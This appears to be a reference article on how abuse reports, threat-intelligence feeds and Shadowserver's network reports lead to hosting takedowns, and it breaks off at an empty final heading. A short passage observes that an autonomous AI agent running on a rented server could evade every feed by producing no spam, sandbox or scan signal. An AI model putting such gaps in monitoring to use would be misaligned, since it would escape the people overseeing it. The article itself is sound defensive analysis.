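# Trusted notifiers and threat-intelligence feeds behind hosting takedowns

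## Who reports internet abuse and who can remove it

Internet abuse is the use of servers, domain names or network connections to harm other people or to break the rules of the company that supplies them. Common forms are spam, phishing pages that imitate a bank to collect passwords, servers that distribute malicious software (malware), child sexual abuse material, and floods of traffic that knock a website offline. The machines involved belong to a very large number of companies in many countries, and no authority has power over all of them. Removal therefore depends mostly on somebody noticing the harm, working out which company supplies the machine or domain name behind it, and sending that company a message called an abuse report. Most of what happens after a report is sent is voluntary. Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues (2017), in *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*, a survey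 of more than 50 studies, note that an average-sized internet or hosting provider can easily receive thousands of these reports a day.

### Reporter, intermediary, resource owner

Jhaveri and colleagues described the system as a chain of seven kinds of actor, from the people who first spot abuse, through those who keep databases of it, to the security firms that use the data to protect their own customers. *Tickets to Hide*, a 2026 study by Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg of a Dutch hosting provider's seized records, condensed the chain to three roles, which are enough for most purposes.

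The reporter finds the abuse and tells someone. Victims occasionally do this, but most reports come from organisations that exist to detect abuse and from security companies that sell protection against it. Other reporters include national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), which pass warnings to network owners in their country, and volunteers who hunt scam sites out of conviction.

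The intermediary is the company that has a business relationship with whoever controls the abusive machine or domain name. This report deals mainly with hosting providers, the intermediaries that rent out servers or space on them.

The resource owner is the person or firm responsible for the machine, site or name itself. The owner may be a criminal or a victim, such as a florist whose website was hacked, and an outside reporter often cannot tell which. A criminal already knows about the abuse, while a victim would probably want to know but may be hard to reach or unable to fix the problem. In both cases the reporter usually does better to write to the intermediary, which can reach the owner and can act if the owner does not.

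### What each intermediary can switch off

The hosting provider is closest to the harmful material. Bijmans and colleagues list its options on receiving a report: ignore it, notify the client, help with the repair, suspend the server, or terminate the client. How precisely the provider can act depends on what it rents out. *Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers* (2015), from an industry body called the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), sets out who controls what. On shared hosting, the provider runs the operating system and the software, so it can act on a single bad page. On a dedicated server, the customer holds the administrator's access, so in practice the provider can only persuade the customer to act or cut off the whole machine. Resellers, who rent space from a host and let it out again, add another party that the report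 must pass through.

A registrar sells domain names to the public, and a registry runs the master list of names for a whole ending, such as .nl or .org. Neither stores the web page, but a registry can place a name on hold, which takes it out of the master list so that it no longer leads anywhere. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system (DNS), lists further options in its *Framework for Registry Operator to Respond to Security Threats*: locking the name against changes, transferring it, or pointing it at different name servers, the machines that translate a name into a numerical IP address. Deleting the name usually works less well than a hold because, as the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *DNS Technical Abuse Choice of Action* explains, the abuser can quickly register it again.

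A hold also stops every service under the domain name, including email and any innocent subdomains, while the site stays reachable for anyone who has its IP address, as Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Effects of Actions at the DNS Level* points out. A florist whose site was hacked could lose its email while the harmful content stays online.

Network operators carry the traffic. An internet access provider can match an IP address to a subscriber, filter the traffic of an infected computer, or confine the subscriber to a "walled garden" with restricted internet access until the machine is clean. The carriers that sell connectivity to hosting companies can disconnect a host altogether, as they did in 2008 with McColo, a host with a bad reputation. Spam fell sharply, but Jhaveri and colleagues report that the spammers then moved elsewhere.

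Specialists disagree about whether a registrar or a registry should act first against an abusive domain. *Report on an Interoperable Approach to Addressing Abuse Handling in the DNS* (2021), from ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC), recommends that the registrar act first except in urgent cases, because it holds the contract with the domain's owner. Seven committee members dissented. They argued that a registry can immediately suspend a domain that a criminal registered for abuse without harming anyone else, and they cited research that phishers themselves register about half the domains used for phishing. They also objected to the committee's claim that terms of service prevent providers from acting. Providers write their own terms, and the dissenters pointed to GoDaddy, a very large registrar and host, which reserves the right to suspend an account at its "sole and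 absolute discretion". The dissenters seem right on this point, since a provider that cannot act against a malware server has usually chosen terms that prevent it from doing so.

### Notifying, blocking, sinkholing and taking down

People in the trade use these four words loosely, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

An abuse report goes to the provider, and a client notification is the provider's message to its customer about the reported abuse. Neither takes anything offline by itself. A client notification may or may not lead to removal, so the number of notifications doesn't show how many removals took place.

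Blocking stops some people from reaching the abuse, but the server keeps running and anyone without the filter can still reach it. A blocklist is a list of addresses or domains from which others refuse mail or traffic, and every mail provider or browser that uses one protects its own users within minutes. Governments sometimes also order access providers to block a domain name. ICANN SSAC's *DNS Blocking Revisited* describes this as a more limited alternative to suspending the name, and the Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025) objects that users get around it easily and the content reappears under new names. The argument for blocking is that it is fast. It nearly always comes before cleanup and may be the only protection for the first hours.

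Sinkholing applies mainly to botnets, which are collections of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. The computers receive commands from a botnet controller, also called a command-and-control server, which they often find by its domain name. A registrar or registry can point that name to a server run by defenders, called a sinkhole. The infected computers then connect to the sinkhole instead, so the attacker loses contact with them and the defenders get a log of their addresses. The computers stay infected, and the original controller keeps running, but it has fewer computers to control, or none.

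A takedown makes content, a server or a domain unavailable at its source, for everyone. Suspending a domain leaves the files on the server, and a new name can make them available again. If the server is suspended instead, the files are removed, but the owner can point the domain at another machine. Neither action removes malware from computers that are already infected. Takedowns can also affect bystanders. Jhaveri and colleagues report that after a 2014 takedown, an affected provider counted about 1.8 million customers still offline, with more than 4 million domains between them.

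### One malware server, from first sighting to suspension

In a hypothetical case, a criminal rents a virtual server with a stolen credit card, registers the name parcel-notice.example, and emails thousands of links to a fake delivery note. Opening the note installs a program that contacts the same server for instructions, so the server is both a malware download site and a botnet controller.

One of the emails reaches a spam trap, an address with no legitimate correspondents that a security non-profit keeps to collect unsolicited mail. The non-profit's system follows the link and runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a suspicious program does. (A honeypot, a decoy system that records whoever attacks it, might have detected the same botnet later, once the infected machines began attacking others.) The non-profit now has the link, the domain, the server's IP address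 and the file's hash, a short code that identifies the file. Such technical traces are called indicators. The non-profit knows more about the server than anyone except the criminal, but it has no power to take the server or the domain offline.

A threat-intelligence provider can publish indicators of abuse, such as a malicious link, in its abuse feed, which is a regularly updated, machine-readable list. Companies that subscribe to the feed then block the link, but only for their own users.

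Next the non-profit checks public registration records to find the hosting company responsible for the IP address and the registrar that sold the domain name. It sends both companies the hash, the logs and the exact times. If the criminal had put a content delivery network (a service that delivers websites from its own machines) in front of the server, the lookup would have led to that network, and the non-profit would have needed another round of letters to find the real host.

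The hosting company logs the report as a ticket. Only the hosting company can connect the address with an account, a payment and a sign-up date, and only it can turn the machine off. M3AAWG's procedure is to confirm the complaint, notify the customer, allow time for a repair, and suspend the service if nothing happens, with termination as the last resort. This procedure assumes an honest customer. For fraudulent accounts, M3AAWG advises taking care not to alert the abuser. This account was paid for with a stolen card, so the analyst suspends the server at four in the afternoon without warning the customer.

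The domain name still works, so by evening the criminal has pointed parcel-notice.example to a copy of the files on a second server in another country, and the infected machines connect to that server. The registrar, or the registry behind it, can now act on the name. If one of them directs it to a sinkhole, the sinkhole's operator learns the infected computers' IP addresses but not who owns them. The computers' access providers can identify the owners and write to them.

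Even when everyone cooperates, this takes at least four organisations. The SSAC report proposed a 96-hour limit for the whole chain. Its dissenters objected that phishing does its damage within a few hours and that many malware and controller domains are active for only a day, so the limit would endorse responses that come too late.

### Why providers rank reports, and reporters

Whether the analyst reads that ticket at noon or on Friday depends on what else is in the queue. M3AAWG published an order of priority for hosting providers in 2015, and Bijmans and colleagues still used it as their reference in 2026. Its main entries are these:

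| Priority | Types of abuse |
|---|---|
| Critical | Child sexual abuse material, other harmful content, theft of the provider's own data |
| High | Botnet controllers, denial-of-service attacks, data theft on or from the network |
| Medium | Malware downloads, phishing pages, password-guessing attacks |
| Low | Spam, websites advertised by spam, hacking |
| Very low | Defaced websites, port scanning, comment spam |

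Copyright complaints have no fixed priority. In North America they tend to rank high or medium, because United States law shields a provider from liability only if it acts on them. M3AAWG also tells providers to judge case by case, and gives the example of a massive spam campaign that deserves attention before the controller of a dormant botnet.

A provider cannot sort the queue using the chart alone, because at first it has only the reporter's word for what kind of abuse it is looking at. Many reports are duplicates, and some are wrong. Acting on a wrong report can cut off a paying customer. In an experiment that Jhaveri and colleagues describe, Canali and colleagues sent false reports to 22 hosting companies, and three of them suspended the account or warned its owner. Checking every claim by hand takes staff time that brings in no revenue, and the abuse often does the provider no direct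 harm.

Providers therefore look for quicker ways to judge reports, such as considering the reporter's record. At a webinar run by eco, the German internet industry association, an analyst from the blocklist operator Spamhaus said that abuse desks sort reports by machine, and that reporters who consistently send well-structured, verifiable reports are more likely to get prompt action (*Handling Abuse Reports and Takedowns*, 2025). A registrar's head of policy added that registrars increasingly check claims against external reputation lists. Whether a provider believes one organisation's report therefore often depends on data from another.

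M3AAWG recommends a priority channel for trusted reporters, such as a contact at a widely used blocklist. Some providers, registries and registrars have put this into agreements with a "trusted notifier", whose notices they promise to handle first. Article 22 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give similar priority to notices from certified "trusted flaggers".

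The evidence that a reporter's reputation speeds up cleanup is less clear than the practice suggests. In another experiment from the survey, Vasek and Moore found that 62% of malware sites were clean within 16 days after a detailed report, against 45% with no report, while a minimal report did no better than none. Cetin and colleagues then varied the sender, using a webmail account, a university and an anti-malware non-profit, and found no significant difference. Those senders were strangers using ordinary email, so we can infer little from the result about a reporter with years of accurate reports, or one whose blocklist can stop a provider's mail.

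The rest of this reference covers two questions. The first is how far takedowns depend on these outside reporters, and how much providers would find and remove without them. The second is whether the same reporters would notice autonomous AI software that is not malware. Such software is driven by an AI model and pursues tasks over long periods without a person directing each step. The invented server was detectable through an email in a spam trap and a file that misbehaved in a sandbox, but a rented server running an AI agent might produce neither. M3AAWG's chart has no line for such a server, and if the agent did nothing more conspicuous than scan other people's machines for open ports, a report about it would start at the bottom of the queue.

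## How abuse feeds detect malicious servers and sites

The non-profit in the parcel-notice case found the server because the criminal happened to email one of its spam traps. Besides spam traps, feed publishers run or draw on honeypots, sandboxes, internet-wide scans, records of domain lookups and certificates, and user reports. Each source detects some kinds of abuse and misses others, so a hosting provider that relies on outside reports will miss the abuse that those sources miss.

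### Honeypots and spam traps

A honeypot is a decoy that might look like an unpatched office server. It logs each visitor's IP address, the time, the passwords and commands they try, and any file they try to install. This mainly produces a list of attacking addresses, many of which belong to hacked machines rather than to the attacker.

Honeypots quickly show what interests attackers. In December 2021, a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging software, became public. Shadowserver, a non-profit that collects abuse data and sends it to network owners, decided not to scan for vulnerable servers itself, but its honeypots recorded other people's scans and break-in attempts.

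A single decoy server, or honeypot, misses a lot, though. *OllamaDrama* (2026) used four decoys that imitated exposed servers for AI language models. About 65% of the source addresses contacted only one of the four, and 8% contacted all of them. An operator with one of these decoys would on average have missed more than half of the addresses. Attackers who choose their victims individually may never touch a decoy. Honeypots also can't detect phishing pages, because those pages don't attack machines.

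Some visitors to decoy systems are harmless. *StallGrid* (2026) describes five decoy industrial control systems that kept their visitors waiting. GreyNoise, a company that classifies internet-scanning addresses, had labelled some of the visitors malicious. Those addresses made 61% of the connections over one industrial protocol and 54% over another, and the rest came from addresses labelled benign or unknown. Shadowserver's scanners were among the visitors, so a publisher who copied the visitor log into a feed would have listed other defenders as attackers.

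To set up a spam trap, the operator puts an unused email address on a web page where address-collecting programs will find it, or revives one that its owner abandoned years ago. The trap stores the sending server's IP address, the links in the message and any attachment. The operator uses this data to compile lists of spam senders and of the domains they advertise. A trap can't catch mail sent to a hand-picked list of victims, or a lure sent by text message.

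A sender that hits a spam trap may still be missing from the blocklists that mail providers use. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, cite an early experiment in which Ramachandran and colleagues used two spam traps. Blocklists of the time lacked 35% of the addresses that had sent spam to the traps, and 20% of the spammers were still unlisted after 30 days.

### Sandboxes and internet-wide scans

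A sandbox runs a file, usually from a honeypot, a spam trap or somebody's upload, and records what the program writes to disk, what it starts and which machines it contacts. Feeds can use the file's hash and the addresses or domains of the servers that control the program.

Some programs reveal nothing when they are run. In *BotScan*, Alam, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,842 samples of malware for routers, cameras and similar devices for at least three hours each. Of these, 89% ran and 84% connected to a controller. For a quarter of the samples, they couldn't determine how the program communicates, because it didn't start or its controller was offline or unresponsive. Sandbox operators also learn little from a program that behaves normally while they are watching, and nothing about one that nobody submits.

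In an internet-wide scan, the defender tries to connect to each address on one or more ports, the numbered entrances through which programs accept connections. The scanner then sends a message in the protocol, or language, of the software the defender is looking for. Many programs reply with a characteristic pattern, such as a fixed sequence of bytes, which analysts call a fingerprint. The scan produces a list of addresses and ports where that software is currently running.

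Scanners cannot check every port on every address. IPv4, the older and still dominant address system, has 4.3 billion addresses with about 65,000 ports each, or about 280 trillion combinations. The newer IPv6 has 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses. Scans therefore concentrate on likely places and miss servers that use unusual ports or don't respond to unknown clients. Shadowserver also removes address ranges from its scans at the verified owner's request, so a hosting company that tolerates criminals could have its own ranges excluded.

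The more basic limit is that a scan for a fingerprint finds only software that somebody has already studied.

### Records of domain lookups and certificates

When a computer needs the IP address behind a domain name, it asks a machine called a resolver. Sensors near resolvers can record which names led to which addresses, and when. Analysts call these records passive DNS. One large commercial collection, DNSDB from Farsight Security, draws on hundreds of sensors worldwide, according to Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017), in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*

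Lookup records are most useful once an analyst has one bad domain, because they show which other names have pointed to the same server. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a system that starts each day with domains that at least five security scanners have flagged, then uses Farsight's lookup records to find related ones. These records don't include domains that nobody near a sensor has looked up yet, or controllers that infected machines reach by IP address, which requires no lookup.

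Two other public records show new names earlier. Registries for most generic endings publish a daily copy of their master list of domains. Websites need certificates for encrypted connections, and the authorities that issue them enter each new certificate, including its domain name, in public logs. An analyst who watches these logs might see parcel-notice.example before the first email goes out. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) used such records in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* to work out when criminals' domains were created. Registration databases gave dates for 62% of 690,502 phishing domains, and adding the master lists, lookup records and certificate logs raised this to 76%.

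A new domain name is only a hint of abuse, since most new domains are legitimate and criminals can choose unremarkable names. Hacked websites usually lack even that hint because their names and certificates are old. Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Technical Report*, funded by the European Commission, that about 25% of phishing domains and 41% of malware distribution domains belonged to legitimate owners whose sites attackers had taken over.

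One known case can lead to many more. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from a single reported phishing link and derives rules that match the rest of the campaign. In a test, it found 77,391 links that were not in the researchers' original data, and 80.5% of them were later flagged by at least one of 90 security engines. The paper presents the remaining fifth as phishing that the engines missed. That may well be true of many of these links, but the reported safeguard is a comparison with top-ranking websites, which would not reveal a small business's site matched by mistake.

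### Reports from users

Some feeds collect reports from people, who notice things that automated sensors don't detect. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) describes AbuseIPDB, a website where administrators report IP addresses that have attacked them and look up addresses that others have reported. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) collects phishing links reported by banks, internet providers, police and security firms.

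Volunteers seem to add most when a threat is new. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat, 2022) studied a community that formed during the pandemic to share threat data. Existing detection systems had already detected 58.4% of the domains on its blocklist when the community listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. Social media posts also sometimes reveal threats before public feeds do. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects threat indicators from these posts. Of 1,126 entries that also appeared in six public feeds within a month, the system collected 18.7% before the feeds listed them.

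User reports can be wrong. Li and colleagues found the address of www.bing.com in a feed that users of the reporting site Badips had compiled, and another Badips feed contained 2,590 addresses of content delivery networks, which each serve many unrelated websites. Users also report only the harm they notice, and the owner of an infected router may not notice any.

### From one attack to hundreds of controllers

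Feed publishers learn the most from these sensors when they use them in sequence. Suppose a non-profit runs a honeypot that imitates a home router with its factory password. An infected camera guesses the password and enters a command to fetch a file from a download server. The honeypot saves the file and the addresses of the camera and the server. The non-profit does not yet know where the controller is.

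The feed's operator runs the malware file in a sandbox, which blocks its attempts to scan for further victims. The malware also connects to an unfamiliar address and sends a short greeting, and the machine that receives it is the controller. Gafgyt malware, for example, opens with a description of the infected device, including its IP address and processor type.

An analyst can now use the greeting as a probe, sending it to other servers with suitable details filled in. Any server that replies as the first controller did probably belongs to the same family. The non-profit can thus list controllers that had no contact with its honeypot.

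Alam and colleagues automated every step after the honeypot. They took samples from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection, and let each one contact its controller from the sandbox. They then resent the sample's opening message from a different address. This worked for at least 72% of the samples, usually without changing the message. Only 3% used messages that varied too much or were too well encrypted to replay.

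The team used past records, which showed that controllers cluster, to decide where to look. In blocks of 256 addresses that contained a known controller of the Mirai family, 0.75% of the addresses had served as controllers, compared with 0.06% in blocks of 4,096. So the team probed the small blocks around 288 earlier controllers, 68,352 addresses in all, and found 382 live ones. Three widely used feeds did not list 64 of them. Probing some of the same blocks every two days for 20 days found 514 more, including 48 that the feeds lacked. Repeated probing helped because a typical controller responded to only one probe in ten.

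In a separate test on 528 known controllers and 800 ordinary servers, almost 99% of the machines that the system identified as controllers were correctly identified, but it missed a quarter of the known controllers. The team defined "controller" broadly, counting any device that admits new machines to a botnet, and 198 of the first 382 belonged to Mozi and Hajime, two peer-to-peer botnets in which infected devices do that job themselves. If such a device is somebody's home router, a hosting provider can't suspend it. The system also didn't send abuse reports. The team lists automatically passing its finds to feeds, and tracking them until they go offline, as future work.

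The chain worked because the camera attacked, the program contacted its controller and the other controllers answered. More generally, a machine or site gets into a feed only after it attacks, sends unwanted messages, lures somebody who complains, answers a probe or matches a pattern that analysts already have. No feed will list a rented server that does none of these things, whatever its owner is using it for.

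### How researchers measure a feed

Li and colleagues defined six measures for comparing feeds. The table applies them to two invented feeds. Feed A has 1,000 addresses, feed B has 800, and 80 appear in both.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Number of distinct entries in a period | 1,000 for A, 800 for B |
| Overlap | Share of a feed's entries that another feed also lists | 8% of A, 10% of B |
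| Exclusive share | Share of a feed's entries that no other feed in the comparison lists | 92% of A, 90% of B |
| Delay | Time from an entry's first appearance in any feed to its appearance in this one | If A lists an address on Monday and B on Thursday, zero for A and three days for B |
| Accuracy | Share of a feed's entries that belong in it | If 50 of A's addresses are harmless, 95% |
| Coverage | Share of everything the feed is meant to list that it does list | If 10,000 malicious addresses exist, 10% for A |

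The overlap of feed A with feed B is |A ∩ B| / |A|, the fraction of A's entries that also appear in B. This fraction depends on which feed comes first, so almost all of a small feed can appear in a large feed while making up only a small fraction of it.

Anyone with copies of the feeds can calculate the first four measures. Measuring accuracy and coverage requires a complete list of what is malicious, which doesn't exist, so researchers use limits and substitutes instead. Li and colleagues set an upper limit on accuracy by counting entries that were almost certainly wrong, such as the addresses of very popular websites.

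The number of abuse reports is the easiest measure to get and probably the easiest to misuse, because a provider with many entries in a feed may be careless or may just be big. In 2013 the security company McAfee ranked the Netherlands third in the world for hosting botnet controllers, and a large Dutch news organisation called the country a paradise for cybercriminals. The hosting industry replied that the country has a lot of servers. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues later gave this argument some support. Using 2015 phishing data on 45,358 hosting providers, they found that structural features such as a provider's size and type of business explained 84% of the variation in abuse counts.

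### What the comparisons found

Li and colleagues compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. The feeds had little in common. Among addresses listed for scanning other machines, 73% appeared in only one feed, as did 88% of those listed for password-guessing and over 97% of those in the remaining categories, which included botnets, malware and spam. Bigger feeds did not reliably contain the smaller ones, and they were not reliably faster or more accurate.

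The team tested the feeds' coverage with a network telescope, a large block of unused addresses that records whatever traffic arrives. Nobody has a reason to contact an unused address, so the traffic comes mostly from machines that scan the internet indiscriminately. In three months, a telescope of over 16 million addresses recorded 20.7 million scanning machines. All the scanning feeds together listed 1.7% of them. About two thirds of these machines contacted fewer than 1,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, so their omission is understandable. But the feeds also listed only about 10% of the scanners that tried more than 10,000. Most feeds typically listed a scanner one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and the slowest feed took almost nine days.

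The feeds also varied in accuracy. Of the 47 feeds, 21 contained addresses belonging to very popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox, so a company that blocked every address on those feeds would have cut its own staff off from sites they used.

Leading commercial vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year for threat intelligence. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators of two leading vendors with each other and with four free feeds, and found almost no overlap. This was despite choices that would tend to exaggerate the overlap, such as treating an indicator as valid for 360 days. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to follow, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both products, and whichever vendor was second listed them about a month after the first on average.

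The same team interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence. Gaps in coverage bothered them less than the researchers expected. They mainly wanted feeds that didn't waste their analysts' time, and a small, well-chosen one met that need. If these customers are typical, vendors have little commercial reason to find every malicious server.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 are narrower, and their results are mixed. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compares three free domain blocklists with the domain names that real users looked up in June 2025. Two of the lists matched none of the same names. Some separation is expected because one covers phishing and scams and the other covers malware, but a network that used only one of them would have missed everything the other caught.

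Lim and colleagues found that a domain registered by criminals for phishing typically reached a blocklist 16.3 days after registration, compared with 86 days for a hacked website. Both delays are measured from registration, not from when the phishing began. A criminal may leave a new domain idle for two weeks, and a hacked website may have been legitimate for most of the 86 days. One blocklist had an average delay of 388.5 days, but it contributed only 236 domains, and the team collected its data only from May 2024, while the team's APWG data went back to July 2021. A domain that the blocklist had carried in 2022 could therefore appear to have been listed years late.

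Alam and colleagues searched the neighbourhoods of controllers already on record, where the feeds' sensors had succeeded before. Three feeds together already listed seven out of eight of the live controllers they found. This does not necessarily contradict the older findings about coverage, because it is little evidence of how well feeds cover parts of the internet where nobody has found a controller yet.

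### Estimating what no feed has listed

Low overlap between feeds suggests that many malicious servers and sites remain unlisted. Capture-recapture, a method from wildlife research, can estimate how many. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count the marked ones.

Feeds A and B can stand in for the two catches. B lists 800 malicious addresses, and 80 of them, or 10%, are also in A. If B is a fair sample of all malicious addresses, then A must contain about 10% of the total. A has 1,000 entries, so the total is about 10,000:

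1,000 × 800 / 80 = 10,000

Together the two feeds list 1,720 different addresses, so on this estimate more than 8,000 are in neither.

The calculation assumes that the feeds are independent, meaning that an address in A is no more and no less likely than any other to be in B. Real feeds often aren't independent. Suppose B's publisher copies 400 further addresses from A. B now has 1,200 entries and shares 480 with A, so the formula gives 1,000 × 1,200 / 480 = 2,500. The estimate has fallen by three quarters, although no server has gone offline. Even without copying, the estimate will be too low if both feeds rely on honeypots, because both will catch the noisiest attackers and miss the quiet ones.

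The formula can be far off, as data from Li and colleagues show. A small feed of password-guessing addresses shared 93% of its entries with a much larger feed, which had 542,167. From these two feeds, the formula estimates a total of about 583,000 such addresses, but the team's nine password-guessing feeds had collected 760,263 between them. Some of those entries were surely mistakes, but most of the gap more likely arose because the two feeds depended on each other or watched the same attackers. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether copying was involved.

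Specialisation causes the opposite error. If A comes from honeypots and B from spam traps, they might share only eight addresses, and the formula would give an estimate of 100,000. For the two domain blocklists with no matches in common, the formula would require dividing by zero. False entries also raise the estimate, because two publishers rarely make the same mistake.

Even perfectly independent feeds would miss harmful servers whose activity no sensor records. If there were 5,000 more rented servers of this kind, neither feed would contain them, so the overlap would stay at 80 and the estimate would stay at 10,000.

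## Shadowserver's free network reports and how they are paid for

An abuse feed helps a hosting provider only if someone there sees the relevant entries, so Shadowserver, the non-profit whose honeypots recorded the Log4j attacks, sorts what it detects by who is responsible for each machine. Every day it sends each subscribing network owner free data about their own network. Shadowserver calls itself the world's largest provider of free daily threat intelligence in the summary of its review of 2025 (*News & Insights*, 7 September 2026). Much of the data it sends concerns machines that need repair rather than shutdown, which limits how much the reports can contribute to takedowns.

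### From a detected event to the network's owner

Shadowserver's reports are built from events. An event is one observation of one machine at one time, such as a scan that finds an unpatched mail server or an infected camera that connects to a sinkhole. In the Help Net Security interview *How the Shadowserver Foundation helps network defenders with free intelligence feeds*, chief executive Piotr Kijewski said that Shadowserver shares about a billion events a day. It had a staff of 30 at the time, so software has to do nearly all the sorting and sending.

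Each event includes an IP address, and public routing data shows which network announces that address to the rest of the internet. Each such network has an autonomous system number (ASN) and usually belongs to a single internet provider, hosting company or other large organisation. Location databases give the address's likely country. Shadowserver's software compares these details with its list of subscriptions. A hosting company can subscribe for its ASN, address ranges or domains, and a national CSIRT subscribes for its country. Subscribers receive only the events that match, which Shadowserver's *Dashboard* pages describe as a "need-to-know basis".

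Shadowserver vets subscribers before sending them reports, because a list of a company's unpatched servers would help anyone who wanted to break in. It checks that they are responsible for the network. Senki's *CEO's Wake Up!*, a 2026 appeal for more funding, describes the recipients as verified network owners and national CSIRTs. A host that tolerates criminals could presumably pass such a check, since it owns its network, and learn which of its customers' servers Shadowserver has detected.

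National CSIRTs can pass the data on to networks that have never dealt with Shadowserver. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre does this through its Early Warning programme. Shadowserver (2025) reports that tens of thousands of network owners receive the data only through such programmes. At the end of 2024, direct subscribers held 49% of the world's IPv4 addresses, up from 36% three years earlier. The share was 63% in Europe, 59% in North America and 29% in Asia. Owners of the remaining addresses receive a warning only if a CSIRT forwards it, so a hosting company that neither subscribes nor joins a CSIRT programme may receive none.

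### One line of a report

The reports are CSV files, plain-text tables that a spreadsheet or a short program can read. The security site Senki counted more than 140 types of report in 2026, most of them each covering a single kind of problem. Since October 2023 each event has had a severity level, so recipients can filter out less urgent events.

Suppose a scan finds a customer's server running an old version of Gitea, a program for storing and sharing source code. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in Gitea in August 2026, and Shadowserver found 8,393 vulnerable addresses on 27 August, according to an article collected in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*. The main fields of an invented line might look like this:

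| Field | Example | Use to a hosting provider |
|---|---|---|
| Time, in UTC | 2026-08-27 03:14:07 | Shows which customer had the address at that moment |
| Severity | Critical | Helps to place the report in the queue |
| IP address and port | 192.0.2.45, port 3000 | Identifies the server and the program on it |
| Network number | 64500 | Confirms that the provider runs the network |
| Country | NL | Helps a provider with several data centres |
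| Tag | Gitea, CVE-2026-60004 | Names the software and the flaw, so the customer can find the right update |

The time matters because a cloud provider may give the same address to two customers in one day. All reports use UTC, so a provider whose logs use local time has to convert the times before matching its logs to a report. Otherwise, it could write to the wrong customer.

A provider can automate the rest with software that looks up the customer, checks whether it has already sent a warning about the same server, and sends the customer a notice naming the flaw. On shared hosting, the provider's staff can install the update themselves, but on a rented server they normally have to wait for the customer to do it.

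In September 2026 Shadowserver found more than 36,000 unpatched copies of Plex, a media server. The flaws in them had no CVE numbers, which security tools use to identify flaws. A provider whose software searched Shadowserver's reports only for CVE numbers would have missed all of these copies.

### Exposed, vulnerable, infected or malicious

The Gitea line doesn't show that anyone has broken into the server. Shadowserver runs two services under one name, which a provider should treat very differently: an early warning service for machines that attackers could exploit, and a victim notification service for machines they have already compromised.

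The numbers of reachable, vulnerable and compromised servers can differ greatly. In August 2026 Shadowserver was tracking over 8,500 servers running Microsoft SharePoint, software for sharing documents within a company, that anyone on the internet could reach. Owners often want their servers to be reachable, and just over 200 of these lacked the fix for a flaw that ransomware gangs were using. In April 2024 Shadowserver reported 2,894 vulnerable installations of Qlik Sense, a data analysis program, and with two partners in the Netherlands it detected 91 compromised ones. A host that suspended every server in an early warning report would mostly cut off customers who had been slow to install an update.

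Other machines are dangerous to third parties although nobody has broken into them. In March 2024 Shadowserver began reporting servers that an attacker could trick into sending each other endless error messages, and it found over 167,500 in a day. A provider has good reason to press the owners for a repair even though they are not victims yet, because an attacker can use such a server against someone else.

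Evidence of an actual compromise comes from sinkholes, from scans for traces that intruders leave behind, and increasingly from the police. When investigators seize a criminal group's database, Shadowserver sorts the victims by network and sends a one-off Special Report. The June 2026 report on the SocGholish malware matters directly to hosting companies because police had obtained login details for about 1.4 million hacked WordPress sites. The data went back to May 2023, so some owners had probably already cleaned up their sites. A provider can reasonably force a password change in such a case, but a three-year-old entry is poor grounds for suspending a customer.

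Servers that criminals rent for themselves are the most obvious candidates for takedown. Shadowserver tracks more than 40 post-exploitation frameworks, which are toolkits that intruders use to control machines after breaking in. It publishes daily totals for these and sends the detailed data to national CSIRTs. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (November 2026) announced daily scans for 15 AI attack frameworks.

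Shadowserver also restricted a March 2026 Special Report to CSIRTs. The report listed domains used by Tycoon 2FA, a service that helped criminals get past two-step logins. The restriction makes sense if some hosts are friendly with their criminal customers, but it means honest hosts depend on their CSIRTs to pass the information on. Microsoft carried out the main Tycoon takedown without depending on hosts, by seizing 330 domains under a United States court order.

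### The scale of the service

Shadowserver's web pages give different numbers of subscribers. The review of 2024 gives more than 9,000 organisations at the end of that year, and the *Dashboard* pages still gave 9,000 in August 2026. But Shadowserver's FAQ page gave "over 6900" in June 2026, and Kijewski said "8000+" in his interview. The lower figures are probably out of date, because the yearly coverage figures rise steadily and show no sign of many subscribers leaving.

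The other numbers are easier to compare over time. The 2020 column comes from *Read First*, a Shadowserver fundraising appeal, and the November 2026 figures come from Shadowserver's home page.

| Measure | March 2020 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct subscribers | Over 4,600 | 9,000 (August 2026) |
| National CSIRTs | 107, in 136 countries | 201, covering 175 countries (end of 2024) |
| New malware samples a day | Hundreds of thousands | 1,115,000 (November 2026) |
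| Malware samples stored | Over 1.2 billion | Over 1.9 billion (November 2026) |

In November 2026 Shadowserver was also sending 214 billion scan packets a day over TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, and 96 billion over UDP, a simpler protocol. Even if every TCP packet tested a different combination of IPv4 address and port, a day's TCP scanning would cover fewer than one in a thousand of the possible combinations.

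### Whether recipients fix the problem

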